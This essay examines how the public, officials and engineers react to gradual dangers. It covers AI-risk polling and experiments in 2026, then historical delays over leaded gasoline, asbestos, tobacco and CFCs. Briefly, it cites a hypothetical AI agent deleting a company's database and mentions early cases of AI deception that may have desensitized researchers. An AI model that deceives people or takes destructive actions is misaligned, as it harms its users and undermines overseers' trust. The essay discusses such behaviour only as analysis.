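AI systems were far more capable in 2026 than in 2023, so concern should probably have grown if it had kept pace with the danger. The steady poll results are evidence that Americans have not become less worried, but they cannot show whether people now need a greater danger to feel the same worry. A pollster could test this by describing the same incident every year, such as an AI agent deleting a company's database, and asking how serious it is. Falling ratings would mean that people's threshold for concern had risen.

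Polls from late 2026 generally found high concern about AI, after a new round of warnings about AI agents acting on their own. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view in September. Worry was also rising in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

These headline figures depend heavily on wording. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But in a poll from around the start of June, only 27% of voters called extinction likely. Much of the gap between that 27% and the later 73% could come from the questions rather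 than a surge in alarm.

### Worry, priorities and action

The poll in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction also asked about political priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% of the 3,008 registered voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. That leaves roughly 2% who did both, or about one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about one in 18 named AI, so voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

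But "don't care" is too strong. A voter who cannot pay the rent may put the cost of living first and still fear AI. Others may see no point in voting on the issue, since 39% of adults in the September poll Labow describes trusted neither party to handle AI well. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Fox News polls in which confidence that the federal government can regulate AI was also low, at 39% in 2023 and 36% in 2026.

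AI still ranked low among voters' concerns just before the November 2026 elections, well behind the economy and living costs, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). These are single readings from different polls, so they cannot show whether AI had moved up or down the list since the first warnings.

People readily support restrictions when a pollster offers them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked what AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. But people can agree with a pollster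 without giving anything up, while a politician who acted on these answers would have to give up something that voters rank higher.

Support seems firmer where people can already see the effects. In Jain's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which were already the most exposed to AI. EconoTimes cites another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community. Discussing Jain's results, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters give AI a higher priority. If so, the public's worry will do little to prevent the first serious disaster, though it might help the response afterwards.

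### What one warning does

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI is doing now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

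The items about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The one contrary result came from the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophe items expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

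The experiments took place between February and June 2024, after both of the 2023 letters and while concern in YouGov's polls was falling. Participants still responded to a new warning, so they had not become immune. But each person took part only once, and the researchers did not study how people respond after several warnings have proved wrong. They could test this by reminding some participants of earlier failed predictions and seeing whether a new warning affected them less.

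The results also cover only individuals. A government office has a fixed budget and a newspaper a fixed number of pages, so one kind of risk may crowd out another in these institutions even if people can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study does not settle whether risks compete in this way for funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

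### False alarms or marketing

Many people think the public would be right to discount these warnings. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and called for serious discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and tries to answer it. Other critics say that safety advocates have cried wolf, since companies keep releasing stronger models and the world has not ended.

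The usual reply, which is logically correct, is that a harmless system today cannot disprove a warning about a stronger one tomorrow. A thousand safe crossings by cars are almost no evidence against a warning that a bridge will collapse under a 40-ton truck. The 2023 statement on extinction also gave no date and did not say that existing models would kill anyone. It called for preparation for a possibility, so the absence of a catastrophe since then does not make it a false prediction.

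The reply works better for some warnings than for others. The March 2023 letter called on companies to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, and they have since trained many without a catastrophe. If no observation could count against a warning, people have no way to learn whether to trust the people who gave it. Anyone who warns about AI could help by saying which abilities they consider dangerous and what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

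Another objection is that the warnings are marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. An essayist in Undark, an online science magazine, asked why the people who build and profit from AI were leading the calls to focus on existential risk. One suggested answer was that it costs them much less to talk about a hypothetical threat than to deal with present harms.

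*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions each one. Investment in AI did rise along with talk of extinction, but ChatGPT may have caused both, by attracting investors and by making people worry about how fast AI was developing. Even if the talk did attract money, it may not have distracted anyone from present harms. A warning can also be true whatever the motive for giving it, and many of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement had no AI product to sell.

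The suspicion may still weaken the next warning, even if nobody shows that warning to be false, because the public may hear it mainly as a sales pitch. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of the people who gave the earlier warnings now partly agree with the critics. In the November 2026 statement, they accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public.

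### Officials and engineers

These polls include very few of the people whose reactions matter most. About 7% of the 1,099 people in YouGov's 2026 survey, fewer than 80, worked in the technology industry, and probably none of them decided whether to release a leading AI model. Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about this group, since they say researchers have become "inoculated against concern" by early, clumsy cases of deception.

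The public statements of such people suggest otherwise. The Future of Life Institute says Amodei has repeatedly warned of threats to millions of lives. By July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement on the pace of AI development. Yet *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes companies weakening their commitments in the same period. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the alarms were "sounding now".

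Companies might weaken a pledge because their staff no longer find the danger alarming, or because the staff are still alarmed but fear losing to a rival. New evidence of danger might help in the first case. In the second, the staff already believe the evidence, as Thiokol's engineers did the night before *Challenger* launched, and the company needs some assurance that its rivals will hold back too.

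A company could test whether its staff had become desensitized by removing the dates and model names from old incident reports and asking staff to rate how serious each incident was. If engineers in 2026 rated an incident from 2023 as much less serious than their predecessors had, they would need to explain what they had learned since then that made such an incident less dangerous.

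## Leaded fuel, asbestos and tobacco: harms recognized decades late

Leaded gasoline, asbestos and cigarettes kept harming people for decades after a credible warning. The harm built up slowly across millions of people, and no single disaster forced a decision. Writers who worry about a gradual critical period for AI expect roughly the same pattern. These histories cover the whole period from the first warning to the correction, while experiments on near misses last about an hour and polls cover a few years.

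Two European collections of such cases, both called *Late lessons from early warnings*, came out in 2001 and 2013. The editors asked of every case when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did, as the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains. For these three products the answers are roughly as follows:

| Product | First credible warning | Decisive evidence | First strong restriction | Scale of the harm |
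|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1922 | 1965 on contamination, 1979 on children | 1972 in Germany, 1973 in the United States | Probably several IQ points for the average American child of the 1970s |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1930 on lung scarring, 1955 and 1960 on cancers | British ban of 1999 | 250,000 to 400,000 deaths expected in the European Union over 35 years |
| Cigarettes | 1950 | 1950 to 1964 | End of American broadcast advertising in 1971 | More than 20 million American deaths from 1964 to 2014 |

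The delay from warning to restriction was about 50 years for leaded gasoline, 100 for asbestos and 20 for cigarettes. These figures depend on which dates are chosen. Britain had rules on asbestos dust from 1931, for example, but hardly enforced them, and German researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1939.

### Two responses to the same chemical

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop its new engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too soon. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that a compound called tetraethyl lead prevented this. In 1922 another chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Midgley replied that General Motors had given the matter serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and expected the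 average street to be almost free of lead.

In October 1924, workers who made the lead additive for gasoline at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at two other plants. New York State banned leaded gasoline, and the Public Health Service called a conference in Washington for May 1925. At the end of the conference, the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales until a committee of scientists could report.

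Robert Kehoe, the industry's toxicologist, argued at the conference that nobody had any evidence of danger to the public. Under this position, which later writers summed up as "show me the data", sales could continue until somebody demonstrated harm. Several doctors argued that the companies should have to prove leaded gasoline safe. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. But an Ohio health official, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, thought that 27 months of public use should have brought any poisonings to light.

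The committee had seven months, in which it examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government did not, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

Comparing the sudden and slow harms in this one case favors the worried view. Sudden deaths in a factory stopped sales across the country within about seven months, whereas slow poisoning by the same compound led to no restriction for nearly half a century. But the deaths' effect as a warning lasted about a year, and they also misdirected the investigation. After seeing workers in straitjackets, the committee looked for obvious lead poisoning in working adults. When it found none, its report reassured the public about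 a different harm that it had hardly been able to examine.

### How Patterson discovered that the baseline had moved

Kehoe compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with men who did other jobs in the same plant. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that some lead was natural and therefore did little harm. Critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes, so Kehoe went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead there too, in the food, the utensils and the villagers' excreta, and took this as confirmation.

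A *contaminated comparison group*, one that has also had the exposure under study, can hide even a large harm. Suppose an illness affects 1% of people never exposed to a poison, and each unit of the poison adds one percentage point to the risk. Workers who carry ten units have an 11% risk, 11 times that of unexposed people. But if the comparison group carries eight units, its risk is 9%, and the workers seem only 1.2 times as likely to fall ill. A larger study of the same two groups would make the 1.2 figure more precise but would not correct it.

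Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found the error while working out the age of the Earth. Uranium turns into lead at a known rate, so the mixture of lead isotopes in very old material reveals its age, provided that no other lead contaminates it. Lead kept contaminating Patterson's samples, even through the laboratory's chemicals. He took extraordinary care to exclude it and calculated an age of 4.5 billion years, when most geologists believed the Earth was 3 billion years old.

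Patterson wanted to know where the contamination came from, so he needed to find out how much lead the world had contained before people spread it around. He looked for samples that industrial lead could not have reached, or had reached only recently, including tuna from the deep Pacific, bodies buried before the Iron Age, and cores of Greenland ice that he could date layer by layer. According to Needleman and Gee, this work showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, although the timeline in the same chapter gives 100 times for the estimate Patterson published in 1965. By either figure, the Mexican villagers were heavily contaminated.

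In a 1965 article, Patterson proposed that scientists call the amount of lead in people's bodies "typical" instead of "normal", and keep "natural" for the amount that was there before human pollution. Kehoe reviewed the article for the journal and recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Representatives of Ethyl offered Patterson research money, which he refused. He then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In 1966 Patterson told a Senate committee that about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year circulated naturally, whereas industry and traffic released millions.

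Leaded fuel is the clearest known case of a moving baseline that an entire profession failed to notice. Kehoe measured lead with reasonable care, and more measurements of living people would only have strengthened his conclusion. Correcting it required a record from before the change that nobody could have updated since. It also helped that Patterson came from another field and did not depend on the lead industry for his income. With AI, somebody would have to make such a record in advance. For example, power grid operators could test now how well their engineers diagnose a fault without help, because once every engineer works with an AI agent, there will be no unaided engineers left for comparison.

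### Five IQ points

Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the European chapter, studied children who had no obvious symptoms. Blood shows recent exposure to lead, but teeth store it, so he collected the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children. His results, published in 1979, showed that children with more lead in their teeth had IQs about five points lower on average. Companies that made the additive dismissed the difference as small.

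Losing five IQ points to lead might be a small harm for one child, but the effect on a population is large. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70. If the average drops to 95, that share rises to about 4.8%. Among a million children, 25,000 more would need a great deal of help for the rest of their lives. The share who score above 130 would fall from 2.3% to about 1%. No doctor could identify the 25,000, because each of them might have scored below 70 anyway. The loss was also mostly permanent.

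By 1979 the United States had already begun to remove lead from gasoline, largely to protect catalytic converters rather than health. General Motors had announced in 1970 that it would fit its cars with converters to meet new air pollution limits, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction in 1973, on health grounds. Ethyl and the chemical company DuPont sued and at first won. In 1976 an appeals court upheld the order, ruling that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

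Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in gasoline fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. If nothing else changed, gasoline had been supplying about three-quarters of the lead in people's blood. But lead from other sources, such as solder in food cans, was probably falling too, so the true share may have been lower. *Lead in petrol* (1990) also reports that blood lead in national surveys from 1976 onward closely followed the use of lead in gasoline. The United States finished phasing out leaded gasoline in 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's prediction.

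The phase-out also gave researchers a comparison group they had lacked, children with almost no lead in their blood, which let them measure the effect of the first small dose. Combined data from seven studies showed a loss of about six IQ points as blood lead rose from below 1 to 10 micrograms per deciliter, considerably more than the loss from 10 to 20. The average American child had a level of 13.7 in 1976, so the steepest part of the harm occurred below typical levels, where researchers had had hardly any children to study. This better evidence became available because governments had already acted, and a government that required it before acting might never have acted.

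Governments also tightened their official standards, but not always because of new evidence of harm. American health officials lowered the blood lead level they considered worrying in a child from 60 micrograms per deciliter in the 1960s to 10 in the early 1990s, as the evidence improved. But the British government set its level at 25 in 1982, after a survey showed that the great majority of people were already below that.

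### Asbestos and the forty-year wait

Asbestos is a fibrous, heat-resistant mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, brakes and cloth. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that its dust was injuring workers' lungs and that the particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. The following year Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom when he started, but nobody checked on the other nine. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that the disease was now less likely to occur because factories took more trouble over dust.

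According to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, insurance companies in the United States and Canada had enough evidence of harm by 1918 to refuse cover to asbestos workers. The British government did not publish a proper study until 1930, when the medical inspector Merewether and the factory inspector Price reported on 363 workers. About a quarter had *asbestosis*, a scarring of the lungs, including 66% of those employed for at least 20 years and none of those employed for less than four. A factory full of recent recruits would therefore have appeared free of the disease. The 66% was probably too low, because people too ill to work had already left.

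Rules on asbestos dust followed within a year. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the builders and insulation workers who handled the finished product and often breathed in more dust. The government brought two prosecutions in the next 37 years.

The cancers caused by asbestos took longer to appear. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers exposed for 20 or more years at one English factory had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960, doctors in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, and some had only played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seem to be enough, and the cancer appears about 40 years later on average. By 1964 most experts agreed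 that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

Gee and Greenberg call the resulting trap the "latency lacuna". By the time disease from one decade's dust appears, factories have become cleaner, and their owners can say that present conditions are safe. Nobody can show otherwise for another 20 to 40 years, by which time the factories are cleaner still and the owners can repeat the claim. Murray had said much the same in 1906.

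Growth in asbestos use widened the gap between the deaths people could count and the deaths still to come. *The Asbestos War*, from the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group, reports that world production rose by 2,000% between the start of the century and the Second World War, or about 21-fold in roughly 40 years. If deaths follow use after 40 years, the mesotheliomas of 1940 came from an industry one twenty-first the size of the one then operating. For every such death in 1940, asbestos use that year would lead to 21 in 1980, even if production never rose again. This ignores changes in how much dust each ton released, but while use is growing, the damage already done by any harm with a long latency is much larger than the damage people can count.

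Workers also judged the danger of asbestos by the colleagues who stayed healthy. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, staff pointed to retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party after 20 or 30 years in the factory. Those who had died or were seriously ill did not attend. Deane had warned in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has a few old survivors who seem to thrive on it, and had recommended comparing death rates instead.

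The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, France in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and the European Union required all its members to do so by 2005. Canada, a large producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization, lost in 2001, and banned asbestos itself in 2018. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, just after experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims the Dutch government expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace was not neutral on asbestos, but a large reduction is plausible because the cancer appears decades after exposure.

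The United States was the last of these countries to ban asbestos, and its ban is only partial. The EPA issued a ban in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned it in 1991. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of white asbestos, the only kind that American industry still used. Chemical companies challenged the rule in court as too strict, while a union and several health groups challenged it as too weak. On November 19, 2026 the same appeals court dismissed all the challenges. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that none of the challengers had standing, the legal right to bring a case, so the court never considered whether the ban was justified. The EPA had planned to reconsider the rule, but the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal* reports that it dropped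 the plan. The ban remains in force, but as the lawyer Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, it does not cover the asbestos already in older buildings.

### Cigarettes and the sale of doubt

Doll had meanwhile helped establish the danger of smoking. In 1950 he and Austin Bradford Hill compared hospital patients who had lung cancer with similar patients who did not. Of the 649 men with the disease, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. Among the smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without it. American researchers published similar findings that year.

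About 96% of the men without lung cancer also smoked, so this comparison group was nearly as contaminated as Kehoe's. The study succeeded because a few men had never smoked and the others smoked very different amounts. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose remarked in 1985 that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, scientists would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Everyone really had been exposed to lead, so Patterson had to go to the Greenland ice to find an unexposed comparison.

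Tobacco companies responded in January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in more than 400 American newspapers. In it, they said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research. Ten years later, the Surgeon General's advisory committee reviewed about 7,000 publications and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs from 1966, and cigarette commercials disappeared from American radio and television in January 1971.

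The tobacco companies tried to make the evidence look less settled than they knew it to be, a strategy historians call *manufactured doubt*. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, who had read the companies' own files, ruled that the leading American companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. An appeals court upheld most of that ruling in 2009. So for tobacco, at least, the claim that an industry misled people on purpose rests on a court's finding of fact.

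Tobacco harms people slowly, which made the deception much easier. A 40-year-old smoker usually feels well, and most smokers never get lung cancer. People can also be exposed to several slow-acting poisons at once. Gee and Greenberg cite research in which asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50. When an insulation worker who smoked died of lung cancer, the asbestos and tobacco industries could each blame the other's product.

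### How much of the delay came from gradualness

Five causes recur in these histories, in very different proportions:

| Cause of delay | Leaded gasoline | Asbestos | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Years for chronic effects | 20 to 40 years for cancers | Decades |
| Diffuse harm | Severe: a small loss in nearly every child | Mild: mesothelioma has few other causes | Moderate: many smokers escape |
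| Contaminated comparison group | Total until Patterson | Slight | Nearly total, but amounts varied |
| Dependence on the product | Engines and refineries | Insulation, brakes, chlorine plants | Addiction |
| Manufactured doubt | Industry controlled the research | Companies tried to suppress results | A court found deliberate fraud |

Latency, diffuse harm and contaminated comparison groups are all forms of gradualness, or follow from it. Dependence and manufactured doubt can delay the response to sudden dangers as well as gradual ones. If gradualness were the main cause of the delays, countries with the same slow harm should have taken about equally long to respond, but they did not.

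Several European countries and Australia banned lead paint between 1909 and the 1930s, while the United States did not ban it indoors until 1971. Germany recognized lung cancer from asbestos as an industrial disease in 1943, some forty years before Britain. Germany reached a strict limit on lead in gasoline in 1976, and Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, chose the same limit in 1981. The diseases developed at the same speed in all these places, so most of the difference in timing must come from politics, money or the quality of institutions. The early refusal by North American insurers to cover asbestos workers is further evidence that a slow harm can be visible to people who keep death statistics and lose money if they ignore them.

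The hundred-year delay over asbestos can be divided in a similar way. For the first 32 years, from 1898 to 1930, nobody in government compared death rates in the way Deane had already described. The next 34 were partly a necessary wait for evidence, because the cancers took time to appear. The last 35 came after most experts had accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Gradualness alone can excuse at most the middle third, and even in that period, strict dust control to prevent asbestosis would also have prevented many of the cancers.

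The economist Kay calls asbestos "a cruel trick that nature played on us" and thinks nobody was fundamentally to blame, although he criticizes the companies' secrecy. His view is fair to the people who installed asbestos in the 1920s, but it is hard to accept as a judgment of anyone who sold it after 1964.

Dependence accounts for some of those later years. American chlorine plants used asbestos diaphragms, and the country treats drinking water with chlorine. Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* quotes a 2022 letter to the EPA in which the head of a chlorine producer warned that a ban would make a tight supply tighter. With gasoline, the companies created much of the dependence themselves. In 1921 Midgley drove a car from Dayton to Indianapolis on fuel that was 30% alcohol and praised the result, but by 1925 he and his superior were saying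 that scientists knew of no alternative to lead. This ratcheting dependence took only about ten years to develop, and by the mid-1930s at least 70% of American gasoline contained lead.

Needleman recalled a DuPont employee explaining, after a good deal of wine, why the company had never developed a safer additive. The employee said that DuPont's economists expected gasoline sales to level off, so the company did not want to spend $100 million on research, and it then looked for medical arguments to support that choice. This after-dinner story is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, more studies of children would not have changed DuPont's decision.

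The effect of gradualness can't be neatly separated from the other causes of delay, though, because they reinforced one another. Manufactured doubt works only where there is some real doubt. A company cannot easily deny that a man in a straitjacket is ill, but it can argue for decades about whether a loss of five IQ points is due to lead, poverty or a badly designed test. A slow harm also allows time for dependence on the product to grow. The European Environment Agency found that misplaced certainty that there was no harm had delayed action in most of its cases, and such certainty is easiest to maintain when nothing dramatic is happening. Gradualness probably made these delays possible, and interests and institutions explain most of their length.

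This is moderately good news for a gradual critical period, since people can change institutions. Governments could pay for research that developers do not control, and make developers liable for damage so that insurers take an interest in the risks. Some AI failures also lack the worst feature of asbestos, the long delay before disease appears, because a laboratory can run an AI agent through the same task a thousand times in an afternoon. Harms that resemble those of lead, such as a general loss of skill among people who rely on AI, are slower to appear. Even the shortest of the three delays, about 20 years for cigarettes, would be far too long if the critical period lasted two years.

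### The fears that came to nothing

People still write about these three products because they turned out to be deadly. People forget warnings that proved wrong, so a collection of ignored warnings will contain only ones that were right. The European Environment Agency acknowledged this problem. Every case in its 2001 volume was a *false negative*, a real danger on which nobody acted in time. Its editors had asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, a *regulatory false positive*, in which a government restricts something harmless, but they received none they considered suitable.

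For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner therefore reviewed the question, building on an earlier study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They gathered 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. A case counted as a false positive only if a government had acted and later evidence gave high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. Just four passed:

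- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture planned for the return of a devastating corn disease. The disease came back, but did far less damage.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and about 40 million people had the injection before it stopped. No epidemic came, and the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in a small number of people.
- In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in humans.
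- American regulators were slow to approve the irradiation of food.

The European chapter concludes that fear of false positives is misplaced, but its figures do not support so strong a conclusion. About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and another third were still undecided. If all the undecided cases proved harmless, the number of false positives would rise from four to about 33. The definition also excludes alarms that regulators never acted on, such as the false claim that a measles vaccine caused autism, though many British parents did act on it. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the earlier study's criteria could label a risk as real without any demonstrated harm, for instance because no safe threshold was known.

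Slow dangers are especially hard to rule out. People could tell within a season whether the flu and the corn disease were serious threats, but the chapter still listed cancer from mobile phones as undecided in 2013, because a tumor might take more than ten years to appear. Gradualness can therefore prolong a mistaken fear as well as hide a real harm, and a search for confirmed false positives will miss most of the slow ones.

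Dividing four by 88 also doesn't give the rate of false alarms, because critics chose the 88 from a much larger number of warnings. That rate affects whether acting on every warning is worthwhile. If one warning in ten is right, it is worthwhile only when ignoring a true warning does more than nine times as much harm as a needless restriction. Leaded gasoline and asbestos would easily have met that condition, but nobody could have known this from the warnings alone.

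A fairer test starts from a list of warnings drawn up before the outcomes were clear. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, collected by an earlier researcher, and judged the warnings a generation later. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. The sample is small and includes only warnings that attracted publicity. Someone applying this pattern would have given more credence to Patterson, who worked at a leading university, than to Deane, who was a government official.

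## CFCs: slow damage that met a fast response

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) also did invisible damage that built up over decades, but the first restrictions came four years after the first scientific warning, and a treaty came thirteen years after it. Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded gasoline, helped develop CFCs in the late 1920s as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them in foam, electronics and spray cans. In 1968 companies sold 2.3 billion CFC-powered cans, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

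### Why the damage outlasts the emissions

In 1974 two chemists in California, Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground and rain does not wash them out, so they drift upward until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

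Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. One atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to Columbia University.

Molina and Rowland expected CFCs to stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If those are average lifetimes and a constant fraction of the gas disappears each year, between 29% and 72% of one year's emissions would remain after 50 years. If a government waited for measurable harm before acting, that harm would continue for generations.

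### From the warning to the treaty

The first response was quick because CFCs in spray cans were easy to replace. Pumps and other propellants were cheap and already on sale. Some consumers stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them, although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

Progress then slowed. Manufacturers argued that the danger was only a theory, and in 1980 they formed an association to oppose further rules. *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances* shows that estimates of the damage varied widely over these years, so the science did not settle the matter. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it did not think such evidence existed.

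In March 1985, 43 countries met in Vienna to agree on a treaty. The United States wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, while the European Economic Community would accept only a 30% cut (Central College, *Ozone Diplomacy*, 2019). The resulting convention provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs.

Two months later, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985) that ozone over the British station at Halley Bay was falling steeply every spring. By 1984 the layer there was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Models had predicted only small changes for at least another ten years. Shanklin first thought the loss might be a local curiosity of interest only to scientists.

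On September 16, 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss came in March 1988. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs, so it eventually kept its promise. In 1990 governments agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

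### How NASA's satellite missed the hole

A NASA satellite had been passing over Antarctica since 1978 without anyone announcing an ozone hole. The popular explanation for this is wrong. According to that explanation, which Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* repeats for students, NASA had programmed its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and its scientists found the low values only after the British paper came out. If it were true, it would be a good example of people overlooking what they do not expect.

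Two of the NASA scientists involved, Bhartia and McPeters, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that NASA's software could reliably process ozone values between 200 and 650 Dobson units (100 units would make a layer one millimeter thick at ground level). The software flagged values far outside that range but did not delete them.

Processing ran about nine months late, so the data for October 1983 were not ready until June 1984. The team noticed the flagged readings within hours and analyzed them within days. After ruling out a fault in the satellite, they compared its readings with published measurements from the American station at the South Pole. Those measurements showed normal ozone, about twice the satellite's values, but they were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake, and the station's scientists later retracted them.

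Halley Bay's measurements would have settled the question, but the British had not sent them to the world data center. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether a satellite could confirm the low values. His letter went to a center that did not run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone there forwarded it to the center that did. New measurements from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984. The team submitted a summary for a conference that December and showed its first map of the hole in August 1985.

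Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, so their account should be read with some caution. But a scientific journal published the retraction of the South Pole figures in 1986, and a reconstruction by RealClimate (2017) also found that the team had noticed the flagged data and checked them against the South Pole. The delay happened because a reference measurement was wrong and nobody had shared good data that already existed. The records that could have revealed the danger near Reagan National Airport were also scattered among several organizations.

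The British team succeeded partly because it had decades of measurements from the same place. Anyone who compared 1984 only with 1983 would have seen a modest decline.

### Whether the hole made the treaty possible

If governments acted on CFCs only because of a shocking discovery, the case would support the view that people need an alarming moment to act. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says that the ozone hole spurred governments to agree to the 1987 treaty. The timing fits, since in March 1985 they could not even agree about spray cans, and thirty months later they agreed to halve CFC use.

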